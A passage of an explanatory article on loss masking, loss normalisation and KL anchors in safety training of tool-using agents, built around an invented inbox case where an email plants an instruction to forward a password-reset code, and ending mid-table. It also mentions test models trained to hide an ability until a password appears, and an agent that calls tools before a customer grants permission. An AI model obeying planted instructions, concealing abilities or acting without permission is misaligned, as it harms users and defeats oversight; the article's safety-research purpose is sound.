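# Training AI agents for safety on selected tokens: loss masks, KL penalties and their side effects

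## What does it mean to train an agent on only some tokens?

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out its tool calls. When the model writes a tool call, such as a search or a request to a mail server, the software runs it and appends the result to the conversation. The model then continues from there, and the loop ends when it writes an answer with no tool call. The model reads and writes all of this as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The full token record of one run, called a trajectory, consists of the prompts, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs (or observations) and final answer.

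One common way to make such agents safer is to train them further on trajectories. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of target tokens, such as those in a demonstration where an agent ignores a malicious instruction. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own trajectories, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the tokens in highly rated trajectories more likely.

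Both methods can treat tokens differently. A trajectory mixes the model's own text with text from the developer, the user and outside tools, and the training loss usually counts only part of it. The loss mask selects that part by giving each token a weight, often 0 or 1. Tokens with non-zero weights are called supervised tokens. The rest are masked, which means the model still reads them as context but its predictions of them don't count towards the loss. The weights therefore determine how much of the training signal comes from the few tokens in which an agent does something safe or unsafe.

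### One trajectory, counted in tokens

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. One email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward a password-reset code to an outside address. Planting an instruction in content that an agent will read is called prompt injection. The token counts in this example are invented.

| Part of the trajectory | Author | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and user request | Developer and user | 400 |
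| Reasoning before the first call | Model | 120 |
| Tool call that fetches the inbox | Model | 25 |
| Tool output: the emails, planted instruction included | Mail server | 600 |
| Reasoning about the emails | Model | 150 |
| Decision: a call that forwards the code, or a refusal in text | Model | 30 |
| Final answer: the summary | Model | 75 |

The total is 1,400, not counting the short confirmation that the server would return after a forwarding call. *ACC* (2026), a paper on long-context training, uses the same structure, with repeated rounds of reasoning, action and observation followed by final reasoning and an answer.

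The usual mask gives weight 1 to the tokens the model wrote and 0 to all others. It keeps 400 of the 1,400 tokens, and the safety decision accounts for 30 of those, or 7.5%. The share rises to 45% if we also count the 150 tokens of reasoning before the decision, where the model might identify the planted instruction as an attack. Even then, more than half of the supervised tokens train the agent to fetch and summarise email.

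### The weighted loss

Training with a mask minimises a weighted cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that token. The token's weight is $w_t$, and $Z$ is a normaliser. The model predicts each token from the recorded history, even where it would have written something different. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) uses this loss with weights of 0 and 1, without dividing by $Z$. Its tool outputs are stored text, so no tool runs during training.

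A token's effect on the model depends on both its weight and how well the model already predicts it. If the model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.05, that token adds about 3.0 to the summed loss, while a token of the summary that the model predicts at 0.9 adds about 0.1. So a decision to which the model assigns low probability can account for more than 7.5% of the loss early in training, and for much less once the model has learned it.

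Loss weights can take values other than 0 and 1. *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentTune, a Python library for building and training agents. Its SFT export gives tool outputs a weight of 0, reasoning and other model text a weight of 1, and tool calls a weight of 2. Lyngkhoi and colleagues double the weight on tool calls because they consider a malformed call a worse failure than imprecise prose.

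In the inbox example, the rule has a side effect unrelated to syntax. A refusal in text gets weight 1 per token and 7.1% of the total weight, while a forwarding call of the same length gets weight 2 per token and 13.2%. A dataset that shows refusals as prose and legitimate work as tool calls would therefore train the agent more strongly, per token, to act than to decline. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because Lyngkhoi and colleagues caution that the library's shipped training path doesn't use everything in the export.

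*Loupe* (2026), a paper on agents that make videos, weights tokens by quality instead of form. Every token in a turn gets the same weight, proportional to that turn's credit score, so good decisions affect training more than poor ones in the same demonstration.

### What to divide by

Some software leaves out the normaliser $Z$. For example, the company Thinking Machines documents its SFT loss as a plain weighted sum. The choice of normaliser changes how much the 30 decision tokens count, as the version of the inbox trajectory with a refusal in text shows. Each of the five parts that the model wrote is a segment, and a turn is everything the model wrote between two inputs from outside. The trajectory has two turns, of 145 and 255 tokens.

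| Method of averaging | Weight of one decision token | Combined weight of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by all 1,400 tokens | 0.0007 | 0.021 |
| Divide by the 400 supervised tokens | 0.0025 | 0.075 |
| Average within each turn, then over 2 turns | 0.0020 | 0.059 |
| Average within each segment, then over 5 segments | 0.0067 | 0.200 |

Dividing the loss by all tokens instead of only the supervised ones shrinks the whole gradient to two sevenths of its size, but doesn't change the tokens' relative weights within this trajectory. It becomes a problem when trajectories contain different amounts of unsupervised text. If the inbox held 6,000 tokens of email instead of 600, each decision token would weigh almost five times less, even though no email token contributes to the loss. *A Pinch of SFT, A Dash of RL* (2026), a paper on advertising agents, divides by the unmasked tokens only.

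Differences in update size also make masks hard to compare. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) notes that in distillation, where a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities, lowering the weights on some tokens also shrinks the whole update. A difference in results might therefore come from the smaller update rather than from the choice of tokens. The method rescales the loss to keep the average weight near one. An experiment that varies a safety mask without such a correction has the same problem.

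Averaging by segment gives short segments more weight than a plain token average does, which suits a 30-token decision. *MindWatcher* (2025) averages within each cycle of thinking and tool use, then across cycles, so that long cycles don't dominate. But each cycle includes its reasoning, so this method is closer to the row for turns, where the decision counts for slightly less than under a plain token average.

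The same question arises for a batch of several trajectories. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) gives the token weights for two ways of averaging. If every token in the batch counts equally, each has weight $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of generated tokens in the batch. If every trajectory counts equally, a token in trajectory $i$ has weight $1/(G L_i)$, where $G$ is the number of trajectories and $L_i$ is the number of generated tokens in trajectory $i$. If the inbox trajectory is batched with a coding task of 3,600 supervised tokens, the safety decision has 0.75% of the weight under the token average and 3.75% under the trajectory average. Token averaging reduces the weight of short refusals most when they are batched with long tasks.

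Developers differ in how much weight they give longer examples in training. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports two stages of SFT. The first averages the loss over all output tokens, and the second averages it per conversation so that long outputs dominate less. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026) gives longer demonstrations more weight in SFT but averages within each trajectory in RL, where long runs would otherwise dominate the update.

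One experiment suggests that normalising the loss differently can change results by several points, even when the supervised tokens stay the same. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent with RL in a setup that often splits one run into several training samples, 2.4 on average. Validation reward peaked at 33.1% when they averaged over all tokens in the batch, and reached 38.2% when they averaged within each run and then over runs. The experiment covered only one coding task and measured capability rather than safety.

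### The main masking policies

The weight on the safety decision varies widely between policies and can depend on whether the decision is text or a tool call. The table assumes equal weights on all supervised tokens. The forwarding column also applies to the harmless case where the user asked the agent to forward something.

| Policy | Refusal in text: supervised tokens (decision's share) | Forwarding call: supervised tokens (decision's share) |
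|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1,400 (2.1%) | 1,400 (2.1%) |
| Assistant tokens only | 400 (7.5%) | 400 (7.5%) |
| Actions only (tool calls) | 25 (0%) | 55 (55%) |
| Last turn only | 255 (12%) | 75 (0%) |
| Final decision only | 30 (100%) | 30 (100%) |
| Opening tokens only (first 10 of each segment) | 50 (20%) | 50 (20%) |
| Errors excluded | 400 (7.5%) | 370 (0%) |

Computing the loss only on actions would skip a refusal written as prose. A developer who uses this mask but also wants to train refusals has to give the agent a way to refuse through a call, or make an exception for the refusal text. Computing the loss only on the last turn includes a refusal in the same turn as the final answer, but skips a call that the agent makes one turn earlier.

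Real training recipes combine these policies. *FaithEyes* (2026) trains models that write code to inspect images, and some of its demonstrations include a deliberately wrong first call that the next call corrects. Its loss covers only the last call's response, so that the model does not learn to make the mistake first. This rule combines last-turn training with error exclusion. *PACT* (2026) starts by applying loss to whole tool calls and the opening part of each stretch of reasoning, then shortens that part until none of the reasoning carries loss. The stated concern is that imitating an expert's full reasoning would constrain the model too much.

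### Masks in reinforcement learning, and the KL anchor

In RL, the targets are tokens that the model sampled, and each token's term in the loss also includes an advantage, a number that sets how strongly to reinforce or suppress that token. Suppose the agent runs the inbox task eight times, and a run scores 1 if it delivers the summary without forwarding the code and 0 otherwise. Runs that score above the average get a positive advantage, and those below it get a negative one. The mask still removes the emails from the loss, because the mail server wrote them and making such emails more probable would not improve any decision. *SPO++* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which observations have zero weight and all the tokens that the model generated in a run share one advantage, whether or not they affected the outcome. RL can also reach behaviour that SFT cannot. *A Pinch of SFT,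 A Dash of RL* points out that masked SFT on a teacher's trajectories amounts to matching the teacher's distribution, and has no direct way to reward a success that the teacher never demonstrated.

Either kind of training can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, and a KL anchor is a common precaution. The developer keeps a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before the safety training, and adds a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For example, when the agent begins to decide what to do about the reset code, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty there is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. In RL with this kind of anchor, the ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each trajectory by a factor that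 rises with its reward, so two trajectories with equal reward keep their old relative odds. The developer also needs a separate mask to select the tokens the anchor applies to, which can differ from those that carry the main loss.

### How a correct mask ends up on the wrong tokens

A mask is a list of weights by position, so it works only if the trainer sees the same tokens in the same positions as the model did. Agent software can easily change these tokens. It decodes the sampled tokens into text to check whether the model has called a tool. A simple loop then stores that text as a message and converts the whole conversation back into tokens for the next turn, which does not always reproduce the original tokens. In an example from He and colleagues, a model may sample the word "having" as "h" and "aving", and the tokeniser may later split it into "hav" and "ing".

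They identify two further causes. Chat templates, which turn messages into model input, can add or drop markers once a message is no longer the latest. Tool-call parsers can change a call's spacing or repair its syntax. If any of these changes removes one token from the inbox agent's early reasoning, every later weight shifts by one token, so the loss includes the first token of the emails and skips the first token of the reasoning after them. Even when the number of tokens stays the same, the loss falls on tokens that the model never sampled. The fault is silent because the conversation can read the same as before and the program often keeps running.

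Dong and Qin (2026) studied the effect of re-tokenising identical text in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*. Deliberately splitting about one token in 25 moved a small model's update 0.556 times as far as swapping in a different batch of data. In ordinary sampling, though, re-tokenising altered at most 5.2% of runs and 0.08% of tokens. In 18 pairs of training runs, the unaltered version beat the version with a tenth of its tokens split 14 times, but the average gain of 1.6 percentage points had an interval from −1.2 to 3.8, which includes zero. This form of the fault is therefore probably minor in most pipelines. Changes to the text itself are a greater concern for agents. They occurred in 4 of 6 constructed tests of chat templates and in all 9 tests that rewrote a tool call, but Dong and Qin did not measure how they affect training.

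The remedy is to keep the sampled tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends storing them in a running buffer. The software decodes the model's output only to decide which tool to run, then adds the tool's response as new tokens without re-encoding the old ones. Each chunk's origin is known when it enters the buffer, so the software can extend the mask at the same time. This requires a chat template that doesn't change earlier tokens when a tool result is added, and 18 of the 19 model families that Hugging Face checked met this requirement.

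The buffer does not help when an agent rewrites its history, for instance by compressing old turns into a summary. The suggested workaround treats everything up to the rewrite as prompt and gives it weight zero. If the inbox agent compresses its history after deciding about the reset code, the loss no longer includes that decision.

A mask can also be empty from the start. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option that restricts loss to assistant messages. It relies on markers in the chat template, which the software adds automatically for known model families. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) found these markers missing from the template of the Qwen3.5 models. Some versions of the software then stopped with an error, while others returned a mask of all zeros and trained on nothing, even though the loss curve looked plausible. Verma suggests quick checks that the mask is as long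 as the token sequence, that its sum is above zero, and that tool outputs have weight 0 and tool calls weight 1. The last check is to decode one trajectory with the mask laid over it and read it. This also guards against confusing two conventions, because "true" in AgentTune's exported mask means that a message is excluded from the loss, the reverse of its meaning in TRL's completion mask.

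## What changes at the tokens that carry no loss?

A loss mask doesn't hold the model's behaviour fixed anywhere. In the inbox example, training on the 400 supervised tokens changes what the model predicts at the other 1,000 positions and how it processes the text there. It can also change what the model does in kinds of conversation absent from the training data.

This happens because a language model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes one token more likely also shifts other predictions. The prediction of a late token also depends on how the model processed the earlier ones, so the loss on the late token trains that processing too.

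### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and chooses between two possible tokens at each position. It gives the token in the training data the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

where $x$ is a feature, a number that describes the context at that position. The weight starts at 0, so every token starts with probability 0.50. Only one token carries loss, and its feature is 1. The slope of its loss, $-\log p$, with respect to $w$ is $-(1-p)x$, or −0.5, so a gradient step of size 1 moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5. The new weight then applies to the masked tokens as well.

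| Feature of the masked token | Probability before the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The masked token with feature 1 gains exactly as much probability as the supervised token, even though its loss was not included in the calculation. The token with feature −1 loses the same amount, and the prediction is unchanged only where the feature is 0.

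Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the general version for a small training step:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u, y_u)$$

The formula gives the change in the model's predictions on another input $x_o$ after a training step of size $\eta$ on input $x_u$ with target $y_u$. $G$ is the error on the training example, which is the predicted probabilities minus the target. $K$ measures how similar the two inputs are by comparing the gradients of the model's outputs on each. $A$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. In the toy case, $K$ is the product of the two features, which is 1, −1 or 0.

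For a sequence, the contributions of all the training tokens add up. Masking a token removes its own $G$ from that sum, but the $K$ that connects it to the supervised tokens remains. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with handwritten digits. When a network learns that an image shows a 4, it also assigns a higher probability to 4 for similar-looking images of other digits, while its predictions for dissimilar images barely change.

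The concern for the inbox agent is that an attacker's instruction to forward an email resembles the user's own request to forward one. If the model represents the two contexts in much the same way, training it to refuse the attacker will make it less likely to obey the user, even if the dataset contains no such request from the user. A developer cannot predict this from the mask, because $K$ depends on the model.

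Training on tokens that a developer doesn't care about can also affect how the model behaves on the tokens that matter. The evidence for this comes from an informal online discussion among alignment researchers, with no controlled comparison. One of them trains test models with a deliberate flaw, such as hiding an ability until a password appears. This researcher found it easier to instil the flaw without damaging other abilities when only the assistant's text carried loss, and thought this mattered most with long system prompts. One suggested reason is that such projects often train only a small add-on to the model, and memorising repeated prompts can take up its limited capacity.

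Another participant said that a friend's customer-service model had made a sexual remark during a demonstration to a potential client. The friend had trained the model on whole conversations, and a user had once made the same remark to it. The participant still expected odd effects like this to be uncommon in ordinary commercial systems.

### How later tokens train the reading of masked text

The second route runs through the model's hidden states, the internal values that it computes at each position and reads again at later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate it out by pretending that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters. If $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

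$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\ \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $i = j$ train the computation at each position to predict the next token, and the terms with $i < j$ train the computation at position $i$ to help with the later prediction at position $j$.

Masking the emails in the inbox trajectory removes every $\ell_j$ that belongs to an email token but keeps the terms in which $i$ is an email token and $j$ is a later supervised token. The loss on the refusal therefore still trains how the model processes the planted instruction, for example whether it treats the text as coming from an email and not from the user. This is desirable because the agent could hardly learn to resist such instructions otherwise, but it also means that the training signal at the masked positions comes entirely from later tokens.

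Wu and colleagues tested how much these terms matter by training models with and without them. In one artificial task, a model could do well only by computing a value early and storing it for later use. Ordinary training reduced the loss to between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on the version of the task. Without the terms for later positions, the loss stayed between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always answers zero has a loss of 1.26.

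On ordinary text, models of about GPT-2's size lost little, apparently because whatever helps with the next token tends to help with later ones too. The gap grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. All of these models are much smaller than current agents, and none of the experiments used a loss mask, so the size of the effect in agent training is unknown.

### What masking a token does prevent

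Masking works well for the narrow purpose of stopping a model from learning to write a particular text. Kosireddy and Lucas (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization*, fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on company emails after adding the same invented signature to 100 of them. When given the first lines of the signature, the model trained without masking completed it in all 100 samples, while the model trained with the signature masked never completed it.

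In a companion experiment, a three-word trigger phrase came before a fixed notice at the end of the email. The model trained with the trigger masked from the loss never wrote the phrase unprompted, but it produced the notice after the trigger in 89% of samples, compared with 75% for the unmasked model. The experiment used one small model and 100 samples per test, so this difference may be noise. The result still shows that a model can learn to respond to a phrase without learning to write it.

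This separation can hurt when the masked text is wrong. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about a tenth of the words in a pretraining corpus with plausible but incorrect ones. They then masked exactly those positions, which a real developer could rarely identify so precisely. Masking increased the damage to the model's predictions on clean text by 13% for GPT-2 and left it practically unchanged for SmolLM2, another small model.

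Keeping the loss on every token and adding a learned "unreliable" flag to the wrong words in the input removed about 40% of the damage in both models. Adding the same flag at random positions removed none. Most of the reversible harm therefore seems to come from later predictions that rely on the wrong words, and a mask doesn't prevent that reliance. The mask also discarded a tenth of the training targets, which probably explains part of its poor results. These results come from pretraining on web text and may not hold for agent trajectories.

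A mask can also affect safety in ways that nobody has explained yet. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares two 120-billion-parameter chat models trained on a corpus with a made-up token throughout. The models differed only in whether that token carried loss. Both behaved equally well at first. After further fine-tuning on risky advice, the model with the token masked was markedly safer in its normal role as an assistant and kept slightly more of its capability.

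### A household agent that doesn't wait for the customer

The most detailed evidence about agents comes from Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*. They used on-policy distillation, which developers often choose as a remedy for exposure bias. The student model generates its own trajectories, and a frozen teacher scores each token that the student wrote. The token's advantage is

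$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid H_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid H_t)$$

where $H_t$ is the full history up to that point. Training reinforces tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does, and suppresses those that it finds less likely. As usual, tool outputs and user replies stay in the history but carry no loss.

The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Kong and colleagues then tested the student on τ²-bench, where an agent handles airline, retail and telecom customers played by another model. In the table, a "premature call" is a tool call that depends on information or permission the agent has requested but not yet received from the customer.

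| Model | Customer-service accuracy | Requests written alongside a tool call | Trajectories with a premature call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 41.5% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Household teacher | 46.0% | 0.67% | 0.4% |
| Student after household training | 6.6% | 94.3% | 55.8% |
| Student after household and customer-service training | 68.9% | 0.24% | 0% |

Household training raised accuracy on household tasks from 12.9% to 85.5%, but the student stopped waiting for customers to reply. In one case it asked a customer for a user ID and, in the same turn, looked up an example ID from the tool's documentation. The software ran the call and never delivered the question to the customer.

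An AI reviewer identified the premature calls without being told which model it was judging. A human agreed with it on 118 of 120 sampled cases. Premature calls occurred in 98 of the 100 customer-service tasks.

The teacher almost never shows this habit with customers, so the student can't simply have copied it. The difference between the two settings is a more plausible explanation. In ALFWorld, the agent gets new information only by acting and has no user to wait for. Training on these household tasks apparently strengthened a general tendency to call a tool next, which spread through the shared parameters to conversations where no token had ever carried loss.

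The same kind of transfer can be harmless or even useful. Distillation on mathematics with a Python tool raised accuracy on household tasks from 12.9% to 40.2% and on customer-service tasks from 41.5% to 51.0%. Distillation on mathematics without tools used training trajectories that contained no tool calls to reward or punish. It still cut the share of problems on which the student tried Python from 70.4% to 14.4%, but accuracy on those problems rose from 16.7% to 38.0%.

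*Keep Policy Gradient in Charge* (2026) reports the opposite fault in an agent that handles bookings and cancellations. The agent was trained by self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the student. The average number of tool calls in its successful runs fell from 2.5 to zero. Late in training, it succeeded at none of the tasks that required it to change something, and its remaining successes were mostly questions it could answer without a tool. An agent trained with ordinary RL never developed the problem. The test had only 20 tasks, 13 of which required a change.

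Kong and colleagues trained for capability and did not test the students against attackers or harmful requests. The side effect still matters for safety, because an agent that acts before it has permission is unsafe whatever its developer was trying to improve. It is unclear how far the result generalises, since all the students were 4-billion-parameter models from the Qwen3 family.

### Which tokens to leave out

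Could a better mask have prevented the fault? Kong and colleagues tried several, using only household data for training. Their main rule compares the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning on household tasks:

$$\Delta_t = \log p_{\text{after}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y_t)$$

Both terms are the teacher's log-probabilities for the student's token $y_t$, given the same history $H_t$. A strongly negative $\Delta_t$ means household training made the teacher much less likely to write that token at that point. The rule removes the loss from the 5% of the student's tokens in each trajectory with the lowest $\Delta_t$. The idea is that those tokens reflect habits specific to household tasks, while the rest reflect more general skill.

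In one excerpt, the student opened a tool call without writing any reasoning first. The marker that opens the call had a $\Delta_t$ of −5.37, meaning household training had made the teacher about 215 times less likely to write it there, so the rule excluded it from the loss. The action inside the call, "inventory", had a $\Delta_t$ of +6.00 and kept its loss. But $\Delta_t$ determines only which tokens carry loss. Training still pushed the student away from "inventory" because its advantage, the ordinary comparison of teacher and student, was −7.45.

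The next table gives the results after 20 updates. Every run also masked tool outputs and user replies. A dash marks a value that appears only in a graph.

| Student tokens left out of the loss | Customer-service accuracy | Requests written alongside a tool call | Household accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 97.1% | – |
| Markers that open and close tool calls | 4.9% | 99.4% | 76.3% |
| Whole tool calls | 3.0% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
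| All tokens with a negative advantage | 3.6% | 83.5% | 80.0% |
| Lowest 2% by advantage | 5.9% | 99.2% | 83.0% |
| Lowest 5% by advantage | 23.5% | 82.7% | 81.7% |
| 5% with the smallest change in either direction | 17.1% | 83.9% | 85.9% |
| Lowest 5% by $\Delta_t$ | 29.9% | 24.3% | 76.6% |

Leaving out a random 5% of tokens, a control that Kong and colleagues show only in the graph, did not protect customer service either.

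Masking the loss on every tool call did not stop the student from calling tools too soon. It still wrote a call next to 99.7% of its requests. The tokens that the successful rule removed suggest why. About 98% of them were in the text outside tool calls, mostly reasoning and planning, and almost none were inside the calls. The markers that open a call were over-represented among the removed tokens, but the rule removed only 19% of these markers. Masking whole calls leaves the loss on all of the reasoning, and because the parameters are shared, that loss can change how readily the student starts a call.

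A fixed list of words to exclude wouldn't have worked either. Of the 547 different tokens the rule removed somewhere in a batch, 366 also appeared among an equally large set with the highest $\Delta_t$. For example, in one sentence "check" can be part of a habit that the teacher has dropped, and in another it can be part of a useful plan.

Suppressing some tokens may also change what the model does at tokens that carry no loss. In the trajectories that Kong and colleagues analysed, 88% of the feedback, measured by its size, pushed the student away from its own tokens. Ren and Sutherland show that suppression can have side effects within a single prediction, because most of the probability it removes goes to whichever option was already the most likely. Suppose a model gives 70% to starting a tool call, 20% to asking and waiting, and 10% to something else. One step of size 1 that suppresses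 the 10% option, applied directly to the model's raw scores, leaves about 83%, 14% and 2%, so asking and waiting becomes less likely even though the training didn't target it.

This squeezing is worst when training suppresses options that were already unlikely. It should be milder in on-policy distillation, where the student has just sampled the tokens being suppressed. Removing all the negative feedback still left the student with a customer-service accuracy of 3.6%, and 7,531 of its 8,573 well-formed calls named tools that didn't exist. Some of the suppression had evidently been keeping its calls valid. Masking only the call markers instead left more than a quarter of the calls malformed.

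The successful rule might do better partly because it trains the student less. The 5% of tokens it removed carried 41% of the total feedback, while a random 5% carried under 6%. To control for this, Kong and colleagues also tried leaving out the 2% of tokens with the lowest advantage, which removed about as much feedback. Customer-service accuracy was only 5.9% in that run, so weaker training alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The control is imperfect because they matched the amounts of feedback on one saved batch, and the match did not last through training.

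Differences of up to about six points in the table may be due to chance. Leaving out the tokens with the smallest change removed only 0.02% of the feedback, which is almost the same as using no mask, yet accuracy was 17.1% instead of 11.5%. The drop from 97% to 24% in requests written alongside a call is much too large to be due to chance.

Even the best mask only partly fixed the problem. The student's customer-service accuracy still fell almost 12 points from its starting point, and it wrote a tool call next to about a quarter of its requests, which it had almost never done before training. It also learned less about household tasks than under the other rankings, reaching 76.6% accuracy compared with 81.7% to 85.9%. A much stricter version of the rule, which kept only the top 10% of tokens, still raised household accuracy to 69.4% and left customer-service accuracy at 31.1%.

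In mathematics, the rule changed the student's use of Python more than its accuracy. After training without tools, the student tried Python on 10.4% of problems under the full loss. With the lowest 5% left out, it tried Python on 29.5%, but its overall accuracy was about a point lower. A separate run used a simpler mask that kept the loss on only the first 1,000 positions of each response. The student's use of Python still fell from 71.0% to 21.6%, close to the 18.0% it reached with loss on every position.

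Adding training data from the affected setting worked better than any of these masks. When Kong and colleagues added customer-service prompts and a teacher for them, the premature calls disappeared and household accuracy fell by only about two points. More varied training data was not enough by itself, since a student trained on household tasks and on mathematics with Python, but not on customer service, still wrote a call next to 25.6% of its requests. To use this remedy, the developer therefore needs to know in advance which settings the training will disturb.

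## Should the model be trained to predict prompts and tool outputs?

Kong and colleagues masked the tool outputs in every run, as most people who train agents do. Under this mask, the inbox agent reads 600 tokens of email but is not trained to predict them. One reason to mask the emails is that the mail server writes them, so the agent will never have to. But a tool output also records what the agent's last action did, and several experiments from 2026 suggest that learning to predict outputs can make an agent more capable, mostly in combination with RL.

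### The case for the usual mask

A model that learns to predict tool outputs also learns to write them. It might write a plausible result itself instead of calling a tool and waiting. The loss curve would not reveal this problem, because it falls as the predictions improve. An inbox agent trained on all 1,400 tokens would learn that emails follow a call to fetch the inbox, so it might invent emails and summarise those.

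The size of this risk depends on the agent's software. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Its software stops the model as soon as it finishes a search query, then inserts the real results, so the model can't go on to invent them. The model could still skip the search and make up a result in its reasoning. No published experiment seems to have counted how often agents do this with and without the mask.

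A second risk, for which there is better evidence, is that the model memorises private data. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on agents that query databases, masks the returned rows partly because training on them would reward memorising the database's contents. In Kosireddy and Lucas's email experiment, a small model memorised an unmasked signature, which shows how strong this effect can be. A model trained on an inbox agent's data could memorise and expose password-reset codes in the same way.

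In RL, the mask also has a mathematical justification. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$, given its prompt, is the product of the model's probabilities for the tokens it writes and the environment's probabilities for the tokens it returns:

$$\log P(\tau) = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}} \log P_{\text{env}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of positions the model wrote, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set the tools wrote. RL changes the parameters $\theta$ to raise the expected reward. The mail server behaves the same way whatever the agent's parameters are, so the second sum doesn't contain $\theta$ and adds nothing to the gradient.

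Removing the mask replaces $P_{\text{env}}$ with the model's own probabilities and multiplies them by the run's advantage. The update then changes the probability the model assigns to the attacker's email, which has nothing to do with the agent's decision. If the inbox agent resists the planted instruction and earns a positive advantage, the email becomes more probable. If the agent fails, the email becomes less probable, even though the agent really did receive it.

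Jin and colleagues tested a loss mask on retrieved text with two Qwen2.5 models and seven question-answering datasets. Without the mask, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.3% to 26.2% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model did worse on all seven datasets, while the smaller one did worse on five and slightly better on two. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which uses a simulated search engine for training, reports a smaller gap for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 36.1% accuracy with the mask and 34.5% without it.

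These results show that applying the RL loss to retrieved text does harm. They are only weak evidence about an ordinary prediction loss, which, unlike the RL loss, always trains the model to give the returned text a higher probability.

### Loss on the prompt

Researchers first studied this question in chat models, where it concerns the user's prompt. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the loss to prompts as well as answers in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*. This helped most when the training data had long prompts with short answers, or few examples. On one dataset of this kind, the model's win rate against a reference model rose from 4.4% to 9.8%, while on another small dataset it stayed at about 33%. Shi and colleagues attribute the gains to less overfitting, because the models had a higher loss on training data but a lower loss on new data.

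They also report an average score over benchmarks of truthfulness, toxicity and ethics. Adding prompt loss raised this average for four of seven training sets and lowered it for three, with changes between −3.1 and +8.3 points. These benchmarks test chat models, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent with tools would behave.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the weights on prompts and answers separately. They trained 525 models, one for each of 35 pairs of weights in each of 15 combinations of base model and dataset. The usual mask never gave the best average score, and full weight on both prompts and answers did so only once. A low to moderate prompt weight usually worked best.

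The best pair of weights beat the usual mask by a relative 6.55% on average. A developer should expect a smaller gain, because this figure compares the usual mask with the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks that measure the gain.

Results from training on prompts may not carry over to tool outputs. A user writes the prompt before the agent acts, while a tool output depends on the agent's action. To predict the output well, the model has to represent what the action does.

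### A terminal agent that learns what its commands do

The most direct comparison for agents comes from Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They took 50,000 trajectories in which the model DeepSeek-V3.2 worked in a computer terminal. About 45% of the tokens were terminal output. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on this data, using the loss

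$$\mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta) = -\frac{\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) + \lambda \sum_{t \in \mathcal{O}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{|\mathcal{A}| + \lambda |\mathcal{O}|}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the usual mask. With $\lambda = 1$, which Zhang and colleagues call ActObs, terminal output counts as much as the agent's own tokens. Prompts stay masked in both versions, and the denominator keeps the scale of the loss comparable. The data and the rest of the SFT procedure were identical.

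All the models then went through the same RL on 2,392 other terminal tasks, with terminal output masked as usual. The RL algorithm, GRPO, compares runs of the same task, as in the inbox example. The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 terminal tasks, with 16 attempts at each. In the table, pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts.

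| Stage | Tokens with loss in SFT | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@16 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | Agent's own | 4.5% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 24.7% |
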